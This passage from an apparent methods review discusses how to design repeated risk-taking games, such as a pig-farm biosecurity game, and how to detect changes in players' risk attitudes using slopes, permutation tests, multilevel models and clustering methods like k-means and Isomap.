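Over all nine rounds, the two groups that saw every result bet about the same, so Bellemare and colleagues concluded that feedback was responsible. Two newer studies reached the opposite conclusion. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion*, varied feedback and decisions separately and found that the effect came mainly from how often people could revise their bets. The newer result deserves more weight because the samples were larger.

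Bets rose over time in all three groups, which matters more for a study of drift, so showing results in blocks did not stop people from changing. The average bet rose by about 5 points among those who chose afresh in every round, and by 20 and 13 points in the other two groups. A designer should still have players choose in every round, because setting one choice for three rounds leaves only a third as many decisions in which to look for a trend. The designer can then vary feedback between players without reducing the number of choices.

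### A comparison group without feedback

Players may change because of the results they see, or because they get bored or used to the controls. To tell these causes apart, a designer needs a second group that plays the same rounds in the same order but learns no results until the end. If both groups change equally, the results are unlikely to be the cause.

Results are hard to hide from players in the pig-farm game because an infection ends the round. Players could instead write down a plan at the start, such as buying protection on turns 1 and 2, and let the computer play the round out of sight. This also solves the problem with the caution score, because the plan covers all six turns whether or not the disease arrives. But players could no longer watch the disease spread and react to it, which is much of what the game is meant to study. Both groups would also have to play by plan so that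 they differ only in feedback.

The comparison group needs to be fairly large. If the change in players' caution scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, a study needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the groups' average changes.

### Paying for every round or for one

The pig-farm game pays for all 32 rounds, which is easy to explain and makes every choice count. But earnings then build up along with experience. Paying for one round drawn at random, as Ert and Haruvy did, avoids this.

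Paying for one random round also allows higher stakes on the same budget. If the pig-farm game paid for one round in 32 at 32 times the rate, an infection in that round would cost $16 instead of 50 cents. The average incentive would be the same, though players might not take a round seriously if it has only a 3% chance of counting. Most comparisons of the two payment rules have found no difference in people's answers, so the case for paying for one random round is stronger in a study of drift.

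A guaranteed minimum payment can remove a player's financial reason to choose carefully, because a player who has fallen too far behind to earn more than the minimum has nothing more to lose. In *Decision-making in Livestock Biosecurity Practices amidst Environmental and Social Uncertainty*, 61 of the 110 players earned less than the $15 minimum and were paid $15 instead. Players fall that far behind only after some rounds, so the resulting change in their choices could look like a change in risk attitude.

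That experiment, which had 18 rounds of 11 decisions each, also had quite different prices. Each level of protection cost $10,000 and an infection cost about $31,000 on average, so a level had to cut the chance of infection by about 32 percentage points to pay for itself. Without protection, infections occurred in only 31% of simulated rounds, so buying it lost money on average. Players still bought slightly more as the game went on. Their purchases, measured as a percentage of the maximum, rose by about 0.2 points per round, although the evidence for this trend is weak (p = 0.06). If the trend is real, experience moved players away from the most profitable choice.

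### Computer or human neighbours

The other 49 farms in the pig-farm game follow fixed rules, so a player who changes is not responding to neighbours who have changed. Real farmers have neighbours who change too. In *The biosecurity collective-risk social dilemma*, Hurlstone, McKie and colleagues studied this situation with 96 participants at an Australian university, who played in groups of four as apple growers facing a fruit fly outbreak.

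In each round, every grower received $25 in revenue, paid $5 in production costs and could pay another $10 for protection. An outbreak wiped out the revenue of all four. Its probability was

p = 1 − σ^(4−k),

where k is the number of growers who paid for protection and σ is the chance that an unprotected orchard does not let the pest in. Each group played 15 rounds with σ = 0.9 (low risk) and 15 with σ = 0.8 (high risk).

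By the same reasoning as in the pig-farm game, protection pays for an individual if it cuts the chance of an outbreak by more than 10/25, or 40 percentage points. At high risk, it cuts the chance by only 10 to 20 points, depending on what the others do, so a grower who cares only about their own earnings should never buy it. Yet if all four buy, each earns $10 for certain, compared with an average of $5.24 if nobody does. At low risk, the growers do better if nobody buys, earning an average of $11.40 each.

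Protection fell over the rounds at high risk and stayed fairly steady at low risk. Growers may have stopped paying because their neighbours did, rather than because they had grown bolder, since contributions usually decline in games where people can benefit from what others pay, even when no risk is involved. In half the groups, players could talk to each other before some rounds. These groups bought more protection than the rest, which also suggests that much depended on what players expected of each other.

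Human neighbours also make an experiment more expensive, because the four members of a group influence each other and the 96 participants therefore provide only 24 independent groups. Computer-run neighbours are better for measuring drift in individuals, and a designer can add human ones later to see whether the same changes appear.

### Does the game measure the same thing as a price list?

A designer might hope to check a game against an established measure of risk attitude. Clark, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing behavioral risk assessment strategies for quantifying biosecurity compliance*, tried this with a related game about following hygiene rules. Players worked in a pig barn and had to go outside once per round. They could leave through a shower, which took time but kept disease out, or through an emergency exit, which was quicker but risked infection. A message gave the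 size of the risk, usually as a number, a word or a gauge.

Players earned about $18.29 in game money per round if they used the shower, and $22.42 if they used the emergency exit and avoided infection. An infection cost them $50 and the round's earnings. The shower therefore earned more on average when the risk of infection exceeded 4.13/72.42, or 5.7%. Players chose the shower 33% of the time when the risk was 1%, 54% at 5%, 81% at 15% and 87% at 25%. They responded strongly to the risk, but a third of their choices at 1% were more cautious than a risk-neutral player's would be.

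After 24 rounds, players completed a Holt–Laury price list. Among the 1,168 who chose at least one safe and one risky option, the correlation between the number of safe choices on the list and use of the shower was only 0.203, so each measure accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Players classed as risk-averse on the list used the shower 66% of the time, compared with 55% for those classed as risk-tolerant. Hurlstone and colleagues found no significant correlation between risk aversion in a set of lottery choices and spending on protection.

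Measurement error explains some of this weakness. If the price list has a reliability of 0.25, the average that Bagaïni and colleagues found for behavioural tasks, its correlation with even a perfectly reliable game score could not exceed 0.5. The observed 0.203 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.41, still far from 1. The 24 rounds of wins and losses before the price list may also have affected the answers. A designer can check for this by giving the list both before and after the game, but should not expect the list to predict how a particular person will play.

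## Measuring change in a single player

Researchers look for drift in one person by examining the player's trajectory, the sequence of scores in order of play. With only 32 scores, they first need to know how much the two halves of a stable player's game differ by chance.

### The half-difference

The analysis starts with a plot of the player's caution scores against the round number, with one colour for high-contagion rounds and another for low-contagion rounds. The plot can show patterns that a single number would hide, such as a burst of buying that follows an infection and ends three rounds later.

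In each round, a hypothetical player either buys full protection straight away, scoring 1, or buys none, scoring 0. The rounds come in random order, and this player happens to face six high-contagion rounds in the first half of the game and ten in the second.

| Rounds with full protection | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| High contagion | 3 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| Low contagion | 1 of 10 | 2 of 6 |
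| All rounds | 4 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The half-difference is the mean score in the second half minus the mean in the first, here 11/16 − 4/16 = 0.44. A positive value means the player bought more protection in the second half.

Suppose a player tosses a coin before every round and buys full protection on heads. This player's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the mean of 16 scores has a standard deviation of 0.5/√16 = 0.125. The difference between two such means has a standard deviation of √(0.125² + 0.125²), or about 0.18. Only about 5% of coin-tossers would have a difference between halves beyond 0.35 in either direction, so a difference as large as 0.44 would be rare among them.

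The threshold is lower for players whose scores vary less, because the standard deviation of the half-difference is about 0.35 times that of the player's scores from round to round. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a half-difference of 0.21 is unusual.

When many players are tested, some will pass the threshold by chance. A 5% test on 1,095 people who never change would flag about 55 of them, half as more cautious and half as bolder, and they could be mistaken for two small groups of changing players. The number would be lower if many players always or never bought protection, because the test cannot flag a player whose scores are identical.

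### A line with a term for contagion

The invented player bought more protection when contagion was high, and had more high-contagion rounds in the second half, so some of the 0.44 comes from the order of the rounds. The share of high-contagion rounds with full protection rose from 50% to 90%, and the share of low-contagion rounds with full protection rose from 10% to 33%. These increases average only 0.32.

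A regression makes this adjustment and uses the exact position of every round:

score = level + slope × round + effect of contagion rate + noise.

The slope is the change in score per round, after allowing for contagion. The contagion effect applies only in high-contagion rounds. The noise is what the rest of the formula does not explain. A perfectly consistent opportunist has a contagion effect of 1 and a slope of 0, even if ten high-contagion rounds fall in the first half and six in the second, which gives a half-difference of −0.25.

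If the trend is steady, the half-difference is 16 times the slope, because the middle of the second half comes 16 rounds after the middle of the first. A slope of 0.02 therefore means a half-difference of 0.32 and a rise of 0.62 between the first round and the last.

The line measures a steady trend more precisely than the half-difference does. For the coin-tosser, chance alone gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.0096, which is equivalent to 0.15 on the scale of the half-difference, whose own standard deviation is 0.18. But the line gives the most weight to the first and last rounds, which are also the least typical. Changing the score in round 1 from 1 to 0 raises the slope by more than half of its standard deviation, but raises the half-difference by only about a third of its own. Refitting the line without those two rounds is a useful check on whether the slope depends on them.

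Researchers can add terms for other settings. When Langle-Chimal and colleagues looked at high-contagion and low-contagion rounds separately, they found that the number of other farms hiding their protection level also mattered. But the evidence was modest (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03), and each extra term uses up some of the information in only 32 scores, so contagion is the only term that clearly belongs in the model.

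### Shuffling the rounds

The usual significance test for a slope assumes roughly bell-shaped noise, but caution scores can pile up at 0 and 1. A permutation test avoids this assumption. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, illustrate it with an experiment on seven asset markets. Average share prices were higher in all three markets where traders had plenty of cash than in any of the four where they had plenty of shares, and the averages of the two groups differed by 72 cents. If cash made no difference, any three of the seven prices were equally likely to have come from the cash-rich markets. There are 35 ways to choose three, and only two give a gap of at least 72 cents in either direction, so the p-value is 2/35, or 5.7%.

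For a single player, the researcher shuffles the order of the scores, fits the line again and records the slope. The researcher repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled slope is at least as far from zero as the original. Trying every order is impractical because 32 rounds have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ of them, but 10,000 random shuffles can estimate a p-value near 5% to within about half a percentage point.

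The shuffle has to account for the treatments. A simple way is to exchange scores only within the same contagion level, high with high and low with low. For the invented player, the arrangements are easy to count if we use the half-difference instead of the slope. About 3% of arrangements give a difference as large as the real one when any score can go anywhere, but this rises to about 8% when scores stay within their contagion level, so the result no longer looks significant.

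With several treatment terms, there may be too few rounds of each kind to shuffle, so the researcher can use the Freedman–Lane procedure instead. The researcher fits the model without the slope, shuffles the residuals, and fits the full model to the shuffled residuals. *Three-dimensional cardiovascular imaging-genetics*, which needed the same adjustment for medical images, used this procedure because it controls false positives. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that the test would be exact if the researcher knew the treatment effects, but it is only approximate because subtracting estimated effects makes the residuals depend on one another.

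Change is hard to detect in players who rarely buy protection. If a player protected fully in only four rounds, all in the second half, about 10% of shuffles would put all four in the same half, so the half-difference cannot reach significance at the 5% level. Reaching it takes at least five such rounds, so a non-significant result for a player with fewer is not evidence of stability.

Shuffling is also reliable only if a score does not depend on the score before it. But players may stay cautious for a few rounds after a scare and then relax. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, simulated sequences with this kind of dependence but no trend, and applied a standard test for a rising trend. The test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time. With 50 values in each sequence, the rate was 8% when neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.2, and 20% when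 the correlation was 0.6. A researcher testing 1,095 stable players would wrongly conclude that about 89 of them had grown more cautious in the first case, and about 219 in the second.

Romano and Tirlea (2024) correct for this problem in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* by dividing the slope by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring rounds, both for the real order and for every shuffle. Their R package, permixOLS, does this. In the simulations with 50 values, the same kind of correction to the trend test brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% for both positive correlations. But the rate was 19% when values tended to alternate strongly between high and low, so the correction is not fully reliable for sequences this short.

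A researcher can check whether the correction is necessary by correlating each round's remainder with the next round's. For a single player, this correlation has a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large to detect a correlation of 0.2. Averaging the correlation over all players gives a much better estimate.

### Slopes that differ between players

Even with a sound test, 32 rounds are often too few to detect drift in one person. Suppose a player starts out fully protecting in a quarter of rounds and gradually increases to three-quarters. A test at the 5% level would detect this large change less than 40% of the time. A stricter threshold of 0.1% would cut the expected false alarms among 1,095 stable players from 55 to about one, but it would detect this player's change only about 4% of the time.

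A multilevel model makes better use of the data by fitting all the players at once. Each player has their own level and their own slope, and the model estimates how widely the true slopes are spread. The idea is that

variance of fitted slopes = variance of true slopes + variance due to noise.

Suppose every player is as noisy as the coin-tosser, so that noise alone would give the fitted slopes a standard deviation of 0.0096. If their observed standard deviation is 0.012, the true slopes have a standard deviation of √(0.012² − 0.0096²), or about 0.007. Over the whole game, that corresponds to a typical change of about 0.22 in the score, up or down.

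With 1,095 players, chance shifts the standard deviation of the fitted slopes by only about 2%, so a gap between 0.0096 and 0.012 would be unmistakable. Most individual slopes would still not be significant, so a researcher could show that some players drift but could not identify many of them.

The same calculation gives a better estimate for each individual. In this example, true differences between players account for 36% of the variance in fitted slopes. If the average slope is zero, the best estimate for a player with a fitted slope of 0.03 is 36% of that, or about 0.011, because large fitted slopes are partly luck. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and software for multilevel models applies it automatically.

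Some players are noisier than others, and their slopes may not follow the bell curve that most multilevel models assume. If many players are perfectly stable and a few change a great deal, shrinkage will understate the change in those few. Shuffling can help test whether the slopes vary more than they would by chance, but it does not improve the estimates. The researcher shuffles the order of each player's rounds, recalculates the standard deviation of the 1,095 slopes, and repeats the process to see how often chance gives a spread as wide as the real one. Correlation between neighbouring rounds can still make the result misleading, because it widens the spread of slopes even when no player has changed in a lasting way.

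### Gradual trend or sudden switch

A player may also change all at once, perhaps on deciding that protection is a waste of money. To look for this, the researcher replaces the slope with a step:

score = level before + jump after round k + effect of contagion rate + noise.

The researcher fits this model for every k that leaves at least five rounds on either side, so that a brief reaction does not count as a lasting change, and keeps the k that fits best. Because this search tries 23 switching points, it can find a large jump in pure noise. The test is fair only if the researcher repeats the whole search on every shuffled sequence.

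Distinguishing a sudden change from a steady one is harder than detecting a change. If a player never protects in the first 16 rounds and always does in the last 16, a straight line still explains 75% of the variation in the scores. A step in the middle likewise explains 75% of the variation in scores that rise steadily. With realistic noise, the difference in fit nearly disappears. For a player who jumps halfway through from protecting in a quarter of rounds to protecting in three-quarters, the step explains about 25% of the variation and the line about 19%. The step model's flexibility could easily produce a gap that small.

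Scores between 0 and 1 can help distinguish gradual change from a sudden switch. A player who has a long stretch of middling scores on the way from 0 to 1 has changed gradually, while one who goes straight from zeros to ones has probably switched. The average of many players cannot show which happened, because it also rises smoothly if each player switches suddenly but in a different round.

### Changed attitude or less noise

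A significant slope can also come from falling noise alone, as some of the shift on the Santa Barbara gamble menu may have done. A logistic choice rule shows how. If A is the advantage of the safe option in the player's own eyes, the chance of choosing it is

1 / (1 + e^(−λA)),

where λ is the player's sensitivity to the advantage, and a higher λ means less noise. (Holt and Laury's formula is the same rule with λ = 1/μ and A as the logarithm of the ratio between the two expected utilities.)

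Suppose the safe option always has an advantage of 1. If λ rises from 0.5 to 2, safe choices rise from 62% to 88%, although the player likes the safe option no more than before. For someone who prefers the risky option by the same margin, safe choices fall from 38% to 12%. As players' choices follow their preferences more consistently, some players will therefore seem to grow more cautious and others bolder. A researcher would expect the same pattern from two groups whose attitudes had changed.

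To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs some choices where the player prefers the safe option and others where the player prefers the risky one.

| Player | Safe choices when safe is better by 1 | Safe choices when risky is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (λ = 0.5) | 62% | 38% |
| Less noise (λ = 2) | 88% | 12% |
| More cautious (λ = 0.5, safe option gains 3) | 88% | 73% |

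The less noisy player and the more cautious player look identical in the first column but not in the second. In the pig-farm game, an opportunist's high-contagion rounds can correspond to the first column and the low-contagion rounds to the second. If the player becomes less noisy, the effect of contagion grows over the game, and a researcher can test for this by letting the contagion effect change with the round number. If the player becomes more cautious, scores tend to rise at both levels of contagion. The method fails for players who prefer to buy protection at both levels, because less noise would also raise both of their scores.

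The units of A also matter. Many researchers measure it as a difference in expected utility, but models of this type have a known flaw, discussed by Belzil and Jagelka (2025) in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*. They predict that extremely risk-averse people choose almost at random. The table shows why, using a choice between $9 for certain and an even chance of $16 or $4, with λ = 10.

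| r | Advantage of the $9 in utility | Predicted chance of taking the $9 | Advantage in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 76% | $1.00 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 61% | $2.60 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 50% | $4.25 |

As r rises, the differences in utility shrink, so the model predicts fewer safe choices from a more risk-averse person. A researcher using the model could mistake growing caution for growing noise. Measuring A as the gap between the $9 and the lottery's certainty equivalent avoids the problem in this example. Another solution is to let r vary randomly from choice to choice.

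Charness and Chemaya suggest in *Repeated experience and consistent risk preferences* that researchers measure risk attitude only after people have gained some experience, because noise falls with practice on price lists and gamble menus. This is sensible for a single measurement, but a study of drift cannot discard the early rounds, because it has to compare them with later ones.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, found that choices became more consistent even without feedback. They asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from the same 15 sets of lotteries five times. By the last repetition, 40% of participants made choices that fitted expected utility with one fixed risk attitude, nearly twice the share in the first. Fewer people picked the safer lottery in one pair and the riskier lottery in a comparable one. These results are consistent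 with people keeping the same risk attitudes and making fewer mistakes.

More consistent choices are not necessarily better, though. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) reports two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between the same pairs of gambles without seeing the outcomes.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
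|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 155 | 28 |
| Pairs of gambles analysed | 47 | 72 |
| Times each pair appeared | 4, in one session | 12, over three days |
| Same choice when a pair came up again | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Change in consistency with practice | Rose | Rose |
| Choices of the gamble with the higher expected value | Fell by 1.7 points per repetition | No clear change |

People increasingly avoided bad outcomes. In the first experiment, they moved towards the gamble with the smaller chance of the lowest prize, and in the second, towards the gamble whose lowest prize was better. If they had wanted the highest expected value all along and only made fewer mistakes, they would have chosen it more often. Spicer and colleagues leave open whether people had always preferred safety and became better at acting on that preference, or came to prefer it.

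Judging by their estimated slopes, 87.7% of participants in the first experiment moved away from expected value. The true share is probably lower, because the slopes came from a multilevel model, which pulls each person's slope towards the group's average. The percentage also counts tiny slopes the same as large ones.

Two other results suggest that more than the noise changed. Even after allowing for practice, participants were less likely to make the same choice again when the repetitions were further apart, as would happen if their preferences gradually drifted. In the second experiment, participants became more consistent but less likely to pick the better gamble when one was plainly superior, possibly because they were tired and paying less attention.

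Tiredness can also distort estimates of risk attitude directly. Belzil and Jagelka analysed 55 paid choices by each of 1,224 Canadian high-school students and found that students made more mistakes when they were tired, when the stakes were low and when the task was harder. Ignoring these mistakes biased the median student's estimated risk aversion by about 50% on the harder of two sets of choices, but made little difference on the easier set. The direction of the bias depended on the task and on the student's risk attitude. A player who stops concentrating late in a long game could therefore seem to become either more or less risk-averse.

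A researcher can sometimes find out whether a player has changed by asking them about their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed 596 Cornell students where their hypothetical retirement investments contradicted each other and let them choose again. The revised choices were mostly more consistent with expected utility. After a repeated game, a researcher could show a player two anchor rounds in which they chose differently. If the player wants to correct one of the choices, it was probably a mistake, but if they stand by both, their risk attitude may have changed.

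## Sorting players into stable and changing groups

Thirty-two noisy scores are rarely enough to tell whether a particular player's risk attitude has drifted. Researchers can instead group players who behave alike, because much of the noise in individual scores cancels out within a group. They usually use a clustering algorithm, which sorts players by similarity. The groups depend on how the researcher describes each player, and a description that leaves out the order of the rounds cannot show change.

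### Grouping that ignores time

Clark and colleagues described each of their 1,000 online players with two numbers, the player's average protection levels in low-contagion and high-contagion rounds. They sorted the players with k-means, a common clustering algorithm. An example with six invented players shows how k-means works.

| Player | Protection at low contagion | Protection at high contagion |
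|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| F | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The researcher first chooses the number of groups, k. With k = 3, the algorithm runs like this:

1. Pick three players at random as starting centres, say A, B and E.
2. Assign every player to the nearest centre. C is 1.50 from B and 1.82 from E, so C joins B. D is 1.70 from B but 1.60 from E, so D joins E, and so does F.
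3. Move each centre to the average of its group. The centres are now (0.1, 0.3), (0.25, 1.25) and (1.53, 2.33).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group. B moves to A's group and D moves to C's, and after that nothing changes.

The algorithm ends with A and B, who buy little protection at any time; C and D, who buy it when contagion is high; and E and F, who always buy it.

Different starting centres can give a worse grouping. If the starting centres are C, E and F, the algorithm puts A, B, C and D together, leaves E and F in groups of their own, and stops. Schubert (2022) explains in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that the standard algorithm finds a solution that its own steps cannot improve, which may not be the best one. Researchers therefore run it from many starting points and keep the solution with the smallest sum of squared distances between players and their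 centres. That sum is 0.12 for the three pairs and 2.98 for the worse grouping.

The elbow rule uses the same sum to choose k, the number of groups. For the six players, the smallest possible sum is 9.35 with one group, 3.02 with two, 0.12 with three and 0.08 with four. Adding a group can always lower the sum, so k can't be chosen by finding the smallest sum. The elbow rule instead chooses the k after which the sum stops falling steeply, which here is three.

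Real data seldom have such a clear bend, and a plot can seem to have one when there are no groups at all. Schubert tried several formulas for finding the elbow on evenly scattered points, allowing up to ten groups, and nearly all of them chose four. Schubert recommends other criteria, including the variance ratio,

[(S₁ − S_k) / (k − 1)] / [S_k / (n − k)],

where S_k is the sum of squared distances with k groups and n is the number of players. For the six players it is 8 with two groups, 115 with three and 77 with four, so three is again the best choice. In Schubert's tests it found the right number in all three data sets that had real groups. But it has no value for a single group, so it cannot by itself reveal that the players form no groups.

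Clark and colleagues used the elbow rule to choose three groups, which they called risk-averse, risk-tolerant and opportunist. The first two together made up 59.3% of players, and opportunists made up the other 40.7%. Some opportunists bought more protection at high contagion than the risk-averse players did. No players showed the opposite pattern to the opportunists, buying a lot of protection only when contagion was low.

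Some players changed groups when the game hid information. Clark and colleagues kept the three centres fixed and sorted the same 1,000 people again, using only the rounds with a given kind of information.

| Rounds used | Risk-averse | Risk-tolerant | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections on other farms visible | 395 | 207 | 398 |
| Infections on other farms hidden | 350 | 290 | 360 |
| Protection on other farms visible | 322 | 290 | 388 |
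| Protection on other farms hidden | 402 | 207 | 391 |

They found a significant difference between the last two rows but not between the first two (p = 0.257), which is odd because the number of risk-tolerant players changes by 83 in both cases. The discrepancy comes from their use of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which adds up the groups' shares in order and measures the largest gap between the running totals. These groups have no fixed order. Counting risk-averse, then risk-tolerant, then opportunist players gives a largest gap of 0.045, the figure they report. Counting from the most cautious group to the least gives 0.083, well above the 0.061 needed for significance at the 5% level, so hiding infections probably did make some players bolder. A test that compares each person's two results would be better, since the same people appear in every row.

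Sorting players this way cannot reveal drift. A player who protects fully in the first half of the game and never in the second has about the same two averages as a player who does the opposite, so k-means puts them in the same group. Clark and colleagues suggest that risk-averse and risk-tolerant players may be "set in their ways", but their evidence is that these players respond little to the contagion rate, which doesn't establish that they play the same way in round 30 as in round 3.

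### Grouping whole trajectories

Langle-Chimal and colleagues kept the order of the rounds by treating each player's 32 caution scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space, where players are close if their scores are similar round by round. They then used an algorithm called Isomap to place the players on a flat map before running k-means. Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced Isomap in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*.

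A four-round game can illustrate the three steps. A 1 marks a round with full protection and a 0 marks a round with none. The game has eight players: one who never protects (0000), one who always does (1111), three who start protecting (0001, 0011, 0111) and three who stop (1110, 1100, 1000).

Isomap first connects each player to their nearest neighbours. If each player gets two neighbours, 0000 connects to 0001 and 1000, because each differs from it in only one round. The connections join all eight players in a ring.

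In the second step, Isomap measures the distance between two players along these connections. The straight-line distance between 0011 and 1100 is 2, the square root of the number of rounds in which they differ, but the distance along the ring is 4. *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (2020) compares this to measuring the distance from Toronto to Athens. A straight tunnel through the Earth would be shorter than the distance over the surface, but a chain of tunnels through London, Frankfurt and Rome would come close to it.

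In the third step, Isomap draws a map on which straight-line distances match the distances along the connections as closely as possible. It calculates possible axes, called eigenvectors. Each axis has a number, called its eigenvalue, that measures how much of the pattern of distances the axis captures. A two-dimensional map uses the two axes with the largest eigenvalues. On this map, the eight players form a regular octagon, with 0000 opposite 1111 and 0011 opposite 1100.

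K-means with four groups splits this octagon into four pairs of neighbours. In one possible split, the pairs could be labelled as players who hardly ever protect (0000 and 0001), who come to protect (0011 and 0111), who nearly always protect (1111 and 1110), and who stop protecting (1100 and 1000). The labels are sensible, but the eight players are evenly spaced, with no gaps between the groups.

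Langle-Chimal and colleagues write that they used the smallest eigenvalues, but this is almost certainly a slip. In the four-round example, the axes with the smallest eigenvalues would put 0000 and 1111 in the same place. K-means could not have separated the players who always protect from those who never do, but in their data it did.

The first step, connecting each point to its neighbours, needs the most care. Tenenbaum and colleagues use the example of points on a rolled-up sheet, where two points on adjacent layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. If each point has too many neighbours, some connections jump between layers. With too few, the data split into separate pieces. In *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002) added a little noise to the rolled sheet and got a badly folded map. In a reply printed with the critique,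 Tenenbaum and colleagues got a good map from equally noisy data by reducing the radius within which points count as neighbours from 5 to 4.6. They recommend trying a range of neighbourhood sizes.

Langle-Chimal and colleagues give results only for 20 neighbours. Connecting every player to every other would test whether the groups depend on that number. Isomap then becomes principal component analysis, an older and simpler way of drawing such maps. In the four-round example, both methods produce an octagon.

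### The four trajectory groups

Langle-Chimal and colleagues used the elbow rule to choose four groups, two that were stable and two that changed over the game. In the table, decision times are differences from the average of all players, and the exponent describes how quickly a group sped up with practice.

| Trajectory group | Players | Typical caution score | Decision time | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
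| Always protecting | 251 | Near 1 throughout | 0.33 s faster | 0.365 |
| Almost never protecting | 337 | Near 0 throughout | 0.56 s faster | 0.332 |
| Rising | 279 (text) or 228 (table) | From low to high | 0.27 s slower | 0.281 |
| Falling | 228 (text) or 279 (table) | From high to low | 0.69 s slower | 0.328 |

The rising and falling groups together contain 507 players, or 46% of the total. One has 279 players and the other 228, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which is which, so it is unclear whether more people became cautious or bold. The answer matters for explaining the change, because a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

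The four groups do not match the three that Clark and colleagues found, because opportunists do not clearly belong to any of the four. Langle-Chimal and colleagues mention opportunists as an example of adaptive players. But because each player gets the treatments in a different order, two perfectly consistent opportunists will differ in about 16 of the 32 rounds. Each will also differ in 16 rounds from a player who always protects and in 16 from one who never does, so opportunists are no closer to each other than to the stable players. Those who happen to get most of their high-contagion rounds late in the game will resemble the rising group, which means some of the 507 may not have drifted.

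Players in the two changing groups took longer to decide than those in the two stable groups. The contrast was sharpest between the falling group and the players who almost never protected, and these two groups' median times did not overlap. Langle-Chimal and colleagues suggest that slow decisions could be an early warning that a player is about to change. But medians for whole groups do not show how well decision time would identify an individual. A player who studies the map before each choice will also be slower than one who clicks the same button every time, whether or not their attitude to risk is changing.

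Everyone got faster with practice. Leaving out the first round, the median time per round followed a power law,

time = a × round^(−k),

where k is the exponent in the table. (This k has nothing to do with the number of groups.) Each time the round number doubled, the time fell by 18% in the rising group and by 22% among players who always protected. Langle-Chimal and colleagues emphasise that the second exponent is 30% larger than the first. Yet the exponents do not separate stable from changing players, since those of the falling group and of the players who almost never protected are practically the same. The real difference is in how long players took, not in how quickly they sped up.

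### Switches, slopes and family trees

The simplest way to find players who change is to count how often each player switches, which doesn't require Isomap. Sharma, Anamika and colleagues (2017) did roughly this in *The Saga of KPR*, using a game where players repeatedly choose a restaurant and, if several pick the same one, only one of them gets in. Some players kept one strategy throughout, some changed it a few times, and others changed it very often.

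Counting switches would be misleading in the pig-farm game. A perfectly consistent opportunist would switch between full protection and none about 16 times, while a player who permanently gave up protection in round 17 would switch only once.

A more informative approach is to fit a line to each player's scores and then cluster the players by the fitted level and slope. *latrend* (2024), a software framework for grouping trajectories, includes this method among many others. Adding a term for contagion gives each player three numbers: a level, a slope and a contagion effect. Consistent opportunists then end up close together.

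The three numbers must be on similar scales. Levels run from 0 to 1, but a slope of 0.02 per round is already a big change, so the slopes would barely affect the k-means clusters. Schubert lists differences in scale among the common reasons k-means fails. Multiplying the slope by 31 gives the change between the first round and the last, which is comparable to the level, but it does not remove the noise. For players who toss a coin before every round, chance alone gives this change a standard deviation of 0.30, so a clustering algorithm will put some of them with the risers and others with the fallers.

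Hierarchical clustering does not require choosing the number of groups in advance. Each player begins as a group of one, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one group is left. A tree diagram, or dendrogram, shows the distance at which each merger happened. In the first example, A joins B, C joins D and E joins F, all at a distance of 0.28. If distance is measured between group centres, the next merger joins A and B with C and D at 1.70. The large gap between 0.28 and 1.70 suggests stopping at three groups.

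The tree from hierarchical clustering can also reveal small groups inside larger ones, such as a few players who rise steeply within a broader rising group. But the algorithm cannot undo a poor early merger, and the standard version is slow with very large samples. It is fast enough for about a thousand players, so it is an easy way to check the k-means results.

### Groups with probabilities

K-means puts every player in just one group, even those almost halfway between two. Latent-class models instead give each player a probability of belonging to each group. The researcher specifies what kind of curve a group can follow, and the software estimates the curves, the group sizes and the players' probabilities together.

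Suppose players fall into two equally common groups. Stable players protect in half of all rounds. Rising players protect in a quarter of the first 16 rounds and three-quarters of the last 16. One player protects 5 times in the first half and 11 times in the second. These choices are 7.3 times as likely from a rising player as from a stable one, so the probability that this player belongs to the rising group is 7.3/8.3, or 88%. For a player who protects 6 times in the first half and 10 in the second, the probability is 45%, so moving one protected round from the second half to the first turns a fairly confident classification into a nearly even one.

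The probability that a player belongs to a group also depends on the group's size. If stable players were three times as common as rising ones, the first player's probability of being a riser would fall from 88% to 71%. K-means does not take group size into account. These percentages assume that each round is independent of the last once the group is known. If players tend to repeat their previous choice, the model will overstate how certain the grouping is.

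The two main models for sorting players are group-based trajectory models and growth mixture models. In a group-based trajectory model, everyone in a group follows the same curve and differs from it only by noise. In a growth mixture model, members of a group can also have their own levels and slopes, scattered around the group's average. The choice of model affects the number of groups. If players' slopes vary smoothly from strongly falling to strongly rising, a group-based model may need four or five groups to cover the range, while a growth mixture model may need only one. Researchers usually choose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours models that fit the data well but penalises each extra quantity they estimate.

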